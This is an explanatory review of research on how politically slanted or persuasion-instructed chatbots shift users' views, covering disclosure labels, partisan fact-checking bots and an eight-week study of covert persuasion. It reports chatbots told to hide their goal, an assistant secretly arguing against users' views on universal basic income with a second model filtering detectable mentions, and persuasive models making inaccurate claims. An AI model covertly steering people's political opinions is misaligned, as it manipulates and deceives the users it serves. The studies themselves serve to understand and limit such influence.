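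In the first task, participants gave their opinions on two obscure topics before and after asking the chatbot about them. The researchers picked topics on which few people would have firm opinions. Conservatives tend to support one topic, either covenant marriage (marriage that is harder to dissolve) or unilateralism in foreign policy. Liberals tend to support the other, either the Lacey Act of 1900 (a law against wildlife trafficking) or zoning for more apartment buildings.

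The table shows how far each group moved compared with members of the same party who used the neutral chatbot. Positive numbers are shifts to the right.

| Users and chatbot | Topic conservatives support | Topic liberals support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats, liberal chatbot | −0.85 | no clear effect |
| Democrats, conservative chatbot | +0.98 | +1.44 |
| Republicans, liberal chatbot | −0.79 | no clear effect |
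| Republicans, conservative chatbot | no clear effect | +1.42 |

These are coefficients from an ordinal logistic regression, which is used for outcomes that have an order but no natural unit. Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives a ratio of odds. For Democrats on the conservative topics, the conservative chatbot multiplied the odds of moving further right by about 2.7 (e^0.98). With only about 50 people in each group, the margin of error runs from 1.3 to 5.4. The statistically significant effects equal very roughly 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations of the change in opinion. That is large, but people had few existing opinions about the Lacey Act.

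On the liberal topics, the neutral chatbot also moved participants from both parties to the left. Fisher and colleagues think this gave the liberal chatbot little room to move them further. The 1.44 and 1.42 are therefore differences between a conservative chatbot and a "neutral" one that was shifting opinion the other way. The conservative chatbot's effect would presumably have been smaller compared with no conversation at all.

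In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They submitted a first budget to the chatbot, discussed its feedback and submitted a final one. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7 percentage points and welfare by 2.7, and gave the money to veterans and public safety. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot added 5.0 points to education and 3.4 to welfare, mostly at the expense of public safety. Both chatbots persuaded people to move about 8% of the budget toward the other party's priorities.

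Those are before-and-after changes, and some of them might have happened with any chatbot. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the chatbot from a participant's own side had a statistically significant effect in all eight comparisons (four budget areas for each of two parties), while the other side's chatbot had a significant effect in four. So the evidence that a slanted chatbot pushes its own side further is at least as consistent as the evidence that it wins over opponents, even though the before-and-after changes were largest among opponents.

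Most participants in the first task treated the chatbot like a search engine. Four in five opened by asking what the topic was, and only about 6% asked for its opinion, compared with 48% in the budget task. Fisher and colleagues had another AI model classify the budget conversations and found no clear difference in the chatbots' persuasive techniques, such as appeals to authority. The chatbots did differ in emphasis, with the conservative one talking more about security, for instance, and the liberal one more about fairness.

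In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used the opinions that models already express rather than a heavy-handed instruction such as a "radical" persona. They measured the positions of 31 models on policy questions and, for each topic in their experiment, picked one whose answers were extreme. Then 1,500 Americans answered four policy questions each. For a random selection of those questions, they first had to discuss the issue with a chatbot for at least three minutes. These conversations made them 5 percentage points more likely to give the answer the model would have given, with effects of 7 points on immigration and 8 on policing.

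Only 3.5% of their messages asked for the chatbot's position, while two-thirds asked for information. But the comparison group had no chatbot and typically answered in 16 seconds, compared with almost four minutes for people who had one. Some of the 5-point difference could come from thinking for longer, or from facts that any chatbot would have supplied. Fisher's neutral chatbot is therefore a better comparison.

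### Noticing the slant and knowing about AI

After both tasks, Fisher and colleagues asked participants whether their chatbot was biased. Only 54% of those with a slanted one said that it probably or definitely was, and the researchers found no sign that these people had been influenced less. This is weak evidence that noticing a slant doesn't protect people from it, because the groups were small and people answered after the conversation, so their answers may partly reflect how it had gone. Telling people about a slant beforehand is a different treatment, and DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that it does reduce a chatbot's influence, in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*.

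Fisher and colleagues also suggest that knowledge about AI protects people from a chatbot's slant, but their main evidence doesn't show this. On the conservative topics, Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people had a coefficient of −0.79, meaning they shifted further left than other Democrats. The regression pools all three chatbots, and a leftward shift is resistance in someone using the conservative chatbot but extra persuasion in someone using the liberal one. To test for protection, researchers have to check whether the gap between the chatbots' effects is smaller among knowledgeable people.

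Aldahoul and colleagues ran a similar test, using familiarity with tools such as ChatGPT, and found no clear difference. Interest in politics and the amount of news people followed didn't matter either. People can be familiar with these tools without understanding how a model can be slanted, so teaching them about AI might still help, but neither experiment shows that it does.

### Chatbots instructed to persuade

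In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, December 2025), Lin and colleagues told chatbots to campaign for a presidential candidate. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. It was instructed to be respectful, stick to facts and adapt its arguments to the person's political preferences. According to Nature Asia, participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them.

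Support for the favoured candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and roughly a third of the increase remained a month later. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her, according to Science in Poland. Smithsonian magazine reports that Harris supporters moved a little over two points toward Trump after talking to the pro-Trump chatbot, and that people whose chatbot favoured their own candidate became somewhat firmer in their views. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the effect was well above what he would expect from a campaign ad, though not huge.

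The effects were about three times as large among more than 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles who talked to chatbots shortly before their 2025 national elections. In Massachusetts, where the subject was a ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effects were in double digits. People probably had firmer opinions about Trump than about psychedelics. Fisher's participants, whose views also shifted a lot, were discussing topics most of them barely knew.

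*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in Science, reports the much larger British experiments. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults talked to one of 19 models, each told to argue for a position on one of 707 issues. The average conversation lasted nine minutes. People rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no such conversation. Among people who initially disagreed, the increase was 15.2 points. Grok 3 raised agreement by 9.1 points, and the most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, raised it by 11.8.

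In one of the experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36 to 42% of the conversation's effect remained, making it much more durable than the effect on Fox viewers of watching CNN for a month.

### Why dense factual claims work

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the chatbots one of eight persuasive strategies. Focusing on facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a chatbot told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to the person's moral values was less persuasive than that basic instruction. Giving the model information about the user added less than half a point on average. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

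The last figure is a correlation, since the researchers assigned strategies, not numbers of claims. Lin and colleagues tested the role of facts more directly by stopping some chatbots from using them. The effect fell by more than half in Canada and, according to Polskie Radio, by 78% in Poland. Some of the drop may have occurred because a chatbot that can't mention facts seems evasive, but both teams reached the same conclusion by different methods.

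The more persuasive chatbots were often less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. A model that has to produce 25 supporting facts in nine minutes probably runs out of accurate ones. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because telling a model to invent information made it slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. In Lin's experiments, the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones in every country, although all of them had instructions to stay factual.

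An operator can shift people's opinions without making false claims or changing the facts a chatbot uses. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested three chatbots that used the same facts about American defence spending, with one arguing for cuts, one arguing for increases and one staying neutral. Among 336 participants, support for defence spending, measured on an eight-point scale, fell by 0.44 with the chatbot arguing for cuts, rose by 0.18 with the one arguing for increases and fell by 0.25 with the neutral one. Only the chatbot arguing for increases had an effect clearly different from the neutral one's.

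Wise and colleagues also report a backfire effect, in which people move away from the chatbot's position. After talking to the chatbot that argued for cuts, 12 of 35 conservatives (34%) wanted more spending than before. But so did 9 of the 35 conservatives (26%) who had used the neutral chatbot, and a difference of three people could easily be chance. Among liberals, 11% moved against the chatbot that argued for increases, compared with 13% who moved in that direction after using the neutral one. This is not good evidence of backfire, and in both Lin's and Hackenburg's experiments opponents moved toward the chatbot's position by more than other people did. (Wise and colleagues also lost 178 of their original 514 participants, for reasons ranging from connection errors to unfinished surveys. If the people who found the chatbot most annoying quit, the study would have missed some resistance.)

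### An outlook compared with an instruction to persuade

Fisher and Aldahoul show that a chatbot can influence people without being told to persuade them. The added effect of telling it to persuade is much less clear, because the studies used different models, topics and comparison groups, and they reported effects variously as odds, shares of people who agree with a model, and points on a scale. None of these experiments ran a direct test, which would give the same model the same outlook for all users, tell it to persuade half of them but not the other half, and compare the results.

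The difference matters because users of branded assistants normally start the conversation and ask for information. Someone who asks Arya about zoning may get a conservative selection of facts, as Fisher's participants did, but Arya would have to be much pushier to resemble Lin's chatbots. The figures of 10 points and more are therefore a poor guide to the effect of a political persona alone.

An operator could add the instruction at any time, and even a small company could make the chatbot persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues had a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, write at least 12 possible replies at each turn. A second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the reply most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, about the same as a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

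### Assigned and chosen fact-checkers

He and colleagues studied assignment and choice separately, using the left-leaning and right-leaning fact-checking bots described earlier. Both bots used GPT 5.1 with web search. The researchers limited each bot to news outlets on its own side and told it to reflect that side's principles. Each bot also had to start with a verdict of "True", "False" or "Unverifiable" and cite a fact-checking site such as Snopes if it could. Participants saw examples of the outlets each bot used, but nobody told them that one bot was liberal and the other conservative.

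Participants first rated their trust in eight political headlines, half of them false, on a five-point scale. In the assigned study, 412 people checked four headlines with one bot and four with the other, in random order. In the choice study, 293 people chose one bot to check all eight, and most liberals and conservatives chose the one on their own side. Everyone then rated the headlines again.

| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, assigned bots | Change in trust, chosen bot |
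| --- | --- | --- |
| True, labelled true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False, labelled false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True, wrongly labelled false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, wrongly labelled true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline changed trust in it about as much as a correct verdict did. Wrong verdicts misled people less when the headline was false, perhaps because people could already spot false headlines to some extent. A verdict of "unverifiable" usually lowered trust, even in true headlines, though in the choice study trust in true headlines rose slightly.

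The bot's politics made little difference. In the assigned study, trust in true headlines rose slightly more when the bot matched the person's politics, but He and colleagues call that difference negligible. They found a clearer pattern when they also considered how far each headline was from the person's own politics. For true headlines, each extra step between the person and the bot on a seven-point political scale changed the shift in trust by

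0.099 − 0.051 × h

where h is the distance between the person and the headline on the same scale. For a headline that fits the person's own politics, h is near zero and a more distant bot does slightly better. At a distance of two steps, the bot's politics stop mattering. At four steps, each extra step costs about 0.1 points, so a bot four steps away would raise trust by about 0.4 points less than one that shared the person's politics. They found no such pattern for false headlines. The researchers also measured distance by asking people about the bots' politics at the end, so someone who disliked a verdict may have rated the bot as more distant because of it.

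He and colleagues suggest that people see AI as objective, whatever sources it uses. The study's design probably contributed too, because both bots were right about most headlines, so they usually gave the same verdict, and both cited the same kind of fact-checking site. People also accept an opponent's verdict on whether something happened more easily than an opponent's argument about whether it was good.

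The experiment had no neutral bot, so it measures the effect of a verdict better than the effect of a slant. When a left-leaning and a right-leaning bot both correctly label a headline true, their politics have hardly affected the verdict. The slant matters more when it leads to mistakes. The right-leaning bot correctly labelled 80 to 86% of true headlines, compared with 88 to 91% for the left-leaning one, so its users were more likely to lose trust in a true headline.

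The table's first row shows 0.16 points more trust among people who chose their bot than among people assigned one, but choice may not explain the difference. The researchers didn't randomly divide one group of people between the two studies. The choice study recruited a nationally representative sample, while the assigned study added 118 people balanced by party to a sample of that kind. Only people in the assigned study switched bots halfway through. And because most moderates and nearly all liberals chose the left-leaning bot, which was more accurate, the choosers got more of their verdicts from it.

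One result is weak evidence that choosing a bot matters. In the choice study, but not the assigned one, conservatives trusted true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press less than liberals did after a correct verdict. The difference was small, and it could come from the bots they chose, conservatives' distrust of fact-checking sites or the different samples.

A single experiment could distinguish between these explanations by asking all 705 people which bot they preferred and then randomly deciding who got to choose, as de Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues did with news articles. Adding a neutral bot would show the effect of the slant itself.

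### Who would have used the chatbot

Experiments that assign people a slanted chatbot show that it can shift views in both parties within minutes, including among people whose party opposes the slant. These experiments don't measure who would have chosen to use that chatbot. Democrats assigned a slanted chatbot in Fisher's study had a one-in-two chance of getting the conservative one, but when He and colleagues offered a choice, only one in nine liberals took the right-leaning bot. Those liberals may also be unusually curious about the other side or open to it.

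In Lin's and Hackenburg's experiments, chatbots had the largest effects on people who opposed their positions, and such people are the least likely to install a chatbot that advertises its politics. The average effect across all participants therefore probably overstates how much a branded assistant changes the beliefs of people who choose it, unless they trust it so much more that this makes up for their views already being closer to its own.

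Experiments that assign people to a slanted chatbot are a better model of an undisclosed slant in a popular assistant than of a politically branded one. People who use ChatGPT for work haven't chosen its politics, and if OpenAI changed them without announcing it, both liberals and conservatives would be exposed. But the effects in ordinary use would probably be much smaller than in these experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would keep up a long, demanding political conversation with a chatbot outside a survey.

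## What a known political label does to a chatbot's influence

A political label gives users information about a chatbot before they read any of its answers. It can make opponents wary enough to discount what they read and supporters trusting enough to check less. A liberal and a conservative who ask Arya about rent control could get the same answer and disagree about how much of it to believe.

Research on source credibility, which dates back at least to work by Hovland and others in the early 1950s, predicts both reactions. People tend to discount information from a source they see as politically motivated or opposed to them. DiGiuseppe and Robison distinguish two ways people could do this, either by ignoring the source to save effort or by paying attention and arguing back.

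By contrast, a political label should make a chatbot more persuasive to supporters. *Oneness With the Source as a Means of Reducing Motivated Reasoning About Climate Policy* (Carpenter and Cruz, 2026) builds on earlier findings that a source persuades people more when it shares their identity, perhaps because they feel at one with it. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), users rated chatbots that shared their opinions as more competent, trustworthy and persuasive. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people look less closely at an AI's reasoning when they agree with its conclusion. But none of this research put a political label on a chatbot.

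### A warning that ChatGPT favours the other party

Around New Year 2026, DiGiuseppe and Robison tested the effect on opponents. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT tried to talk each person out of one such belief over three rounds of conversation. The researchers told it to be persuasive but not to invent evidence.

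Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw no information about bias. Another quarter read that AI systems can be biased but that companies try to prevent it. The third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed, so Republicans read that it leaned left and Democrats read that it leaned right. The last group also read true but selective facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. For example, Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and Republicans read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler.

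Without a warning, ChatGPT reduced agreement with the mistaken belief by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The general note about bias made no detectable difference. The reduction was 0.93 points after the milder partisan warning and 0.86 after the stronger one, so these warnings cut persuasion by 23% and 28%. Most of ChatGPT's effect therefore remained even after the stronger warning, but the share of participants who changed their minds completely fell proportionally more, from 34.4% to 22.1%.

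The stronger warning may have reduced ChatGPT's effect by more than 28%. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people who had just endorsed a mistaken belief, and some of them would probably have given a milder answer the second time even without a conversation. If that accounted for 0.3 points of the 1.20-point change, for example, ChatGPT's real effect was 0.9 points, and the warning removed 38% of it. The experiment had no group without a conversation, so we don't know how large the correction should be.

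The researchers had another AI model compare pairs of transcripts to find out how the warning worked. People who had read the stronger warning wrote and argued more but were not more dismissive, so they seem to have resisted by thinking of objections rather than ignoring ChatGPT. The effect also appeared when someone's mistaken belief conflicted with their own party's position, so people were not simply defending the party line.

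Both partisan warnings also made people less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. Over a year, a label might reduce a chatbot's influence on opponents more because they stop using it than because they argue with it.

### Naming the source and disclosing its purpose

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether telling people this protects them from persuasion. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued on behalf of an unnamed campaign for one of 60 policies on which Hackenburg's chatbots had been relatively persuasive.

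One group saw no label. A second saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the conversation. A third saw the same label and the instructions given to the chatbot, including the position it would argue for, the method it would use and an order to conceal its goal.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no label, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 when people had seen the instructions. The AI label probably failed to reduce the chatbot's influence because people already knew they were talking to a chatbot. At least 98% of every group knew this, and 29.5% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found the same result for written messages. Nearly 95% of its participants believed the label about who had written the message, but they were persuaded just as much.

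In Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their*, 403 Americans debated the same model under either an American or a Chinese name. Before the conversation, people trusted the intentions of the "Chinese" chatbot less, but it changed their minds about as much as the "American" one did. This doesn't necessarily conflict with DiGiuseppe and Robison's result. Their stronger partisan warning had an effect of about 0.22 SD, and Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst's experiment could rule out only differences larger than 0.28 SD. The introduction to each chatbot also praised it as state-of-the-art and never suggested that it was biased.

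*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short lesson instead of a label. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, a chatbot usually argued against the person's view. Some people first read a paragraph explaining that chatbots can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information", that someone can instruct them to persuade, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. Reading it reduced the change in people's views by 48% (margin of error 37 to 60%), which was only about 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. People's general trust in AI did not clearly fall.

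In the second experiment, another group also learned which side the chatbot would take, which is close to what a political brand tells people. The extra information made no clear difference, but the margin of error for each warning's effect was more than 3 points either way, so a modest additional benefit could have gone undetected.

Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked, but DiGiuseppe and Robison's general note did not. The most likely explanation is the wording. The note described bias as an imperfection that companies were trying to fix, whereas the warning told people that someone might be using the chatbot to manipulate them. People seem to become more careful when they suspect a motive or think the bias is directed at their own side.

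A political brand may not make users suspicious. A liberal can tell from Gab's slogan about "conservative principles" which way Arya is supposed to lean, but the name Truth Search suggests accuracy, and calling Grok "non-woke" implies that xAI has removed a bias. People may also disregard a lean they recognise, as they mostly did when He and colleagues gave them partisan fact-checking bots.

### When a chatbot takes the unexpected side

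*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with chatbots labeled by party. The researchers asked 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to pick a political issue and explain their position. They then randomly assigned each person a chatbot that represented one of the parties and either agreed or disagreed with that position. The chatbot's first message made its party and its stance clear, for instance by agreeing with a Democrat from the viewpoint of many Republicans.

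The table compares three of the combinations with the fourth, in which a chatbot from the person's own party agreed with them. Differences are in points on a scale from 0 to 100, and negative numbers mean less polarisation.

| Chatbot | How much warmer people felt toward their own party than the other | How far apart they thought the parties were on the issue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other party, agreed | −5.3 | −9.6 |
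| Own party, disagreed | −3.1 | −4.6 |
| Other party, disagreed | −3.0 | no clear effect |

Polarisation fell most when a chatbot labelled with the other party agreed with the user. This made people warmer toward that party and made them see it as closer to their own position. When a chatbot labelled with the user's own party disagreed, it mainly made people cooler toward that party and less confident that the party shared their view. The −3.0 in the last row disappeared when the researchers looked only at people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position.

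Kim and colleagues attribute this to Americans expecting Republicans to hold Republican opinions. A Republican chatbot therefore gives a Democrat reason to reconsider their view of Republicans when it agrees with the Democrat, but not when it argues for Republican opinions. Even a typical member of the other party can surprise people, though, because they often misjudge what that party believes. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 500 people felt 4.3 points warmer toward the other party after ten minutes with a chatbot that answered as an ordinary member of it.

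An unexpected position can also be better evidence about a policy than an expected one. As a made-up example, suppose a conservative assistant praises 95% of tax cuts that would work and 85% of those that wouldn't. Someone who thinks a tax cut has a 50% chance of working should raise that estimate to only 53% if the assistant praises the cut, because the assistant also praises most tax cuts that wouldn't work. If the assistant criticises the cut, they should lower the estimate to 25%, because it criticises ineffective tax cuts three times as often as effective ones.

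Kim's experiment supports the idea that surprises change what people think of the parties, but participants did not clearly change their own policy positions in any condition. Nearly all of the effects had disappeared when the researchers surveyed participants again at least four weeks later.

The researchers also told the disagreeing chatbots, but not the agreeing ones, to correct the impression that the parties are further apart than they really are. That instruction could have caused part of the effect of disagreement from a person's own party, but not the larger effect of agreement from the other party.

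People were most satisfied with the chatbot from their own party that agreed with them, and they also trusted AI most after talking to it. This pairing of shared party and agreement, which a branded assistant normally offers its supporters, did the least to reduce polarisation. The experiment had no unlabelled chatbot for comparison, so it can't show whether this pairing increased polarisation or left it unchanged.

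### Whether a friendly label reassures supporters

To measure reassurance, researchers would have to tell a random half of participants that a chatbot shares their politics, tell the others nothing, and compare how much the chatbot persuades each half. No published experiment appears to have done this, and DiGiuseppe and Robison tested only hostile labels.

Kim's data allow a partial test, because some people heard agreement from their own party and others heard it from the other party. If a friendly label makes agreement more convincing, the first group should have become firmer in their views than the second, but they did not. Agreement from the other party left people about 1 point more extreme than agreement from their own, a difference that could easily be chance. However, people were rating a statement based on their own words, so many of them probably agreed with it strongly from the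 start and had little room to agree more.

*@Grok Is This True?* includes the closest test of a real brand, an experiment on how people react to fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity. When people knew that Grok had written a fact-check, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to it. They did not differ in this way over Perplexity's. Democrats may have trusted Grok less, Republicans may have trusted it more, or both, so the result is better evidence that a brand affects people's reactions than that it reassures supporters.

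News labels provide some indirect evidence. *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?* (Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues, 2025) found that 2,011 Americans strongly preferred news from outlets on their own side and rated news attributed to AI as poorly as news from the opposing side. A conservative label might therefore make conservatives trust an AI more, or their distrust of AI news might outweigh the label's effect.

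Supporters could also become more critical. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, reading the chatbot's instructions made people argue back more, and the increase did not clearly depend on whether they already supported the policy. A conservative who thinks Arya will always praise his side has good reason to discount its praise of a tax cut, but one who thinks it is the only honest chatbot may accept that praise without checking. It is still unknown which reaction is more common among Arya's users.

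### An open slant compared with an undisclosed one

The evidence suggests that an undisclosed slant persuades opponents more than a disclosed one. A chatbot that would move them 10 points without a warning might move them about 7 after a partisan warning and about 5 if they had read its instructions. This comparison is rough, because the warnings came from different experiments and people read them immediately before the conversation. Users see a brand every day, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suspect that even their strong disclosure would lose some of its effect with repetition.

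An undisclosed slant could be either more or less persuasive to supporters than an open one. Hiding the slant prevents any suspicion it might cause, but also loses any trust that a shared political identity would bring.

A label's average effect therefore depends heavily on who uses the assistant. Suppose that 90% of a branded assistant's users are supporters and the rest are opponents, that it would persuade everyone equally without a label, and that the label cuts its effect on opponents by 28%. If supporters don't react to the label, the average effect falls by 2.8%. If the label makes the assistant about 3% more persuasive to supporters, that cancels the loss. Political labels may therefore give the most protection to opponents, who would rarely use the assistant.

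An undisclosed slant in a popular assistant would reach many more opponents without warning them. Hiding it is also risky for the operator. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who learned of the hidden instructions wanted stronger penalties for the campaign. The operator may gain little from hiding the slant in daily life, since the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that hidden persuasion changed views little.

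## How much political persuasion reaches people in ordinary use

Most of the experiments described so far ensured that a political conversation took place. In the summer of 2026, the political scientists Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla instead let people use a general-purpose chatbot for whatever they liked, and secretly instructed it to argue with some of them about politics when the chance arose. Their paper, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, is the best evidence so far on how much effect a hidden instruction has in everyday use.

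### An assistant with a hidden opinion

The researchers built an assistant with the usual features, such as web search and voice, on two existing models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. People who used another chatbot could import a summary of their preferences from it. For four weeks, everyone had the same version and earned money for small tasks, such as planning a trip, so that the assistant would become as familiar to them as ChatGPT is to its users.

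Velez and colleagues then randomly divided the 3,160 people who were still active. For 1,422 of them, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against their view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone with no conditions. If someone had no view, the researchers randomly chose which side the assistant would argue. The assistant could raise the subject only briefly, at most once per conversation, and only if the conversation already touched on something related, such as jobs or taxes. A second AI model checked for clumsy mentions, and if it found one in a reply's last paragraph, the software deleted that paragraph before the user saw it.

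This lasted eight weeks. The researchers paid everyone $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

The researchers chose universal basic income (UBI) because they expected it to be an easy case. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it relates to everyday worries about money and work. AI companies also have a plausible motive to promote it, since some people in the industry see it as a response to jobs lost to AI.

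At the end, 2,566 people answered three questions about UBI. Some of those who had used the unmodified assistant then had one conversation with another chatbot that openly argued against their view, as the chatbots in survey experiments do. Everyone else chatted about autumn. All of them then answered the questions again, so the researchers could compare the two kinds of persuasion in the same population.

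| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift in views on UBI | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Increase in users' sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |

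One open conversation shifted people's views about ten times as much as eight weeks of hidden persuasion. The error range for the eight-week effect of 0.034 is from almost zero to 0.07, and shorter surveys during those weeks showed no clear effect in any week. The 1-point shift in the hypothetical vote could also be chance, since its error range is from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

An effect this small could still matter in a very popular product. If an assistant used by 44% of American adults, as ChatGPT is, shifted its users' votes by 1 point, the shift among all adults would be about 0.4 points, roughly the effect of Fox News's arrival on the 2000 election. A real company would probably achieve less, because many of its users would already agree with the side it argued for.

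### Four in ten never met the topic

Participants whose assistant was given the hidden instruction had about 65 conversations each, and the assistant mentioned UBI in about two of them. The researchers had expected nearly everyone to come across the subject, but after five weeks only a third had.

Velez and colleagues responded by adding an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and suggesting economic topics on the home page. These changes were the same for all groups. The share of participants who had seen at least one mention of UBI almost doubled in the remaining three weeks, but reached only 60%. They estimate that reaching that share without the changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

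Some mentions were too balanced to count as persuasion, particularly when the assistant was supposed to oppose UBI, because it often described the policy's benefits first. The researchers therefore also measured the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the assistant clearly argued its assigned side. Among those who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised this share by 51 percentage points.

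The 0.034 SD is an average over everyone who had the hidden instruction, including people it never reached. Assuming those people did not move at all, the whole effect came from the ones who were reached:

effect on people reached = effect on everyone / rise in the share reached = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

This is the same reasoning as dividing by the share of choosers in a choice experiment. If the balanced mentions also shifted some views, the true figure for the people reached is slightly lower.

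If limited reach were the only reason the average effect was small, the 51% of people who were reached should have moved by about 0.36 SD, like those who had the open conversation. The average over everyone would then have been about 0.18 SD (0.36 × 0.51). The actual average was less than a fifth of that, so something besides limited reach also reduced the effect.

### Why the people it reached barely moved

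The hidden arguments were short. In a typical conversation with a hidden mention, the sentences that named UBI totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The hidden mentions also appeared in answers to questions about other topics. Someone who asks how to budget for a new baby may skim a remark about government payments and has little reason to think it over or reply to it.

The effect also had time to fade. People in the open conversation answered the questions immediately afterwards, while others might have last seen UBI mentioned weeks earlier. In the 24 hours before completing the final survey, about a quarter of respondents had a conversation in which UBI could naturally have come up. Among them, the same division gives an effect of 0.14 SD on the people reached, which is twice the overall figure but only two-fifths of 0.36. The researchers did not assign people to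 have such conversations, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

A pilot study on the same platform helps to show whether persuasion is limited because the topic rarely comes up or because a passing remark has little effect. Before the main experiment, the researchers gave half the participants a version of the assistant that covertly emphasised the benefits of social media for mental health, and gave the rest a balanced version. They then paid both groups to discuss social media with it. The covert version moved views by 0.17 SD. The effect fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and to 0.03 SD after nine weeks, by which point it could have been chance.

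So a hidden slant can persuade people when they are already discussing the subject. The pilot's effect was five times that of the eight weeks on UBI, although it was about half that of the open conversation. (Part of the difference could come from the topic, or from the pilot's instruction, which let the assistant argue at length.)

More mentions did not clearly produce more persuasion. To predict how often each participant would encounter the topic, Velez and colleagues reran conversations from the first four weeks with the hidden instruction switched on. The third of participants with the most predicted mentions later had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the effect was no larger in the first group. However, the experiment could have missed an effect of repetition. If the effect had grown in proportion to the number of conversations,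 the top third would have moved by about 0.05 SD and the bottom third by about 0.02, a difference too small for the experiment to detect. The result also provides little evidence about people who read hundreds of slanted answers over several years.

### What users noticed

Even with this restrained version, participants in the hidden-instruction group were slightly more likely than the control group to feel that the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, both by 0.11 SD. Their trust in the assistant did not clearly fall, and they sent about as many messages as other participants. But the researchers were paying them to have ten conversations a week, so they were less likely to quit over an odd remark about UBI than ordinary users, who can easily switch from ChatGPT to Gemini.

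Arguing more forcefully would probably put users off more. The researchers took 437 real opening messages to which the assistant had replied with a hidden mention of UBI, and generated new replies under an openly persuasive instruction. They scored both sets with a reward model, a program trained to predict which replies people will like. The openly persuasive replies scored 0.41 SD lower on average, and the gap was wider when they brought up UBI. This is consistent with the survey answers, though the scores predict which replies people will like, not whether customers will leave.

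Brief, infrequent political remarks have little effect, but remarks long enough to persuade are easier to notice, so an operator that wants to keep its slant secret faces a trade-off.

### How often politics comes up

If a chatbot tries to persuade users only when they bring up politics, its influence depends on how often they do so. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations with Claude from one week in late September. About 0.51% of US conversations were about elections or voting, and 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, broadly defined to include following the news and navigating government services. People asked whom or what to vote for in about one conversation in 10,000.

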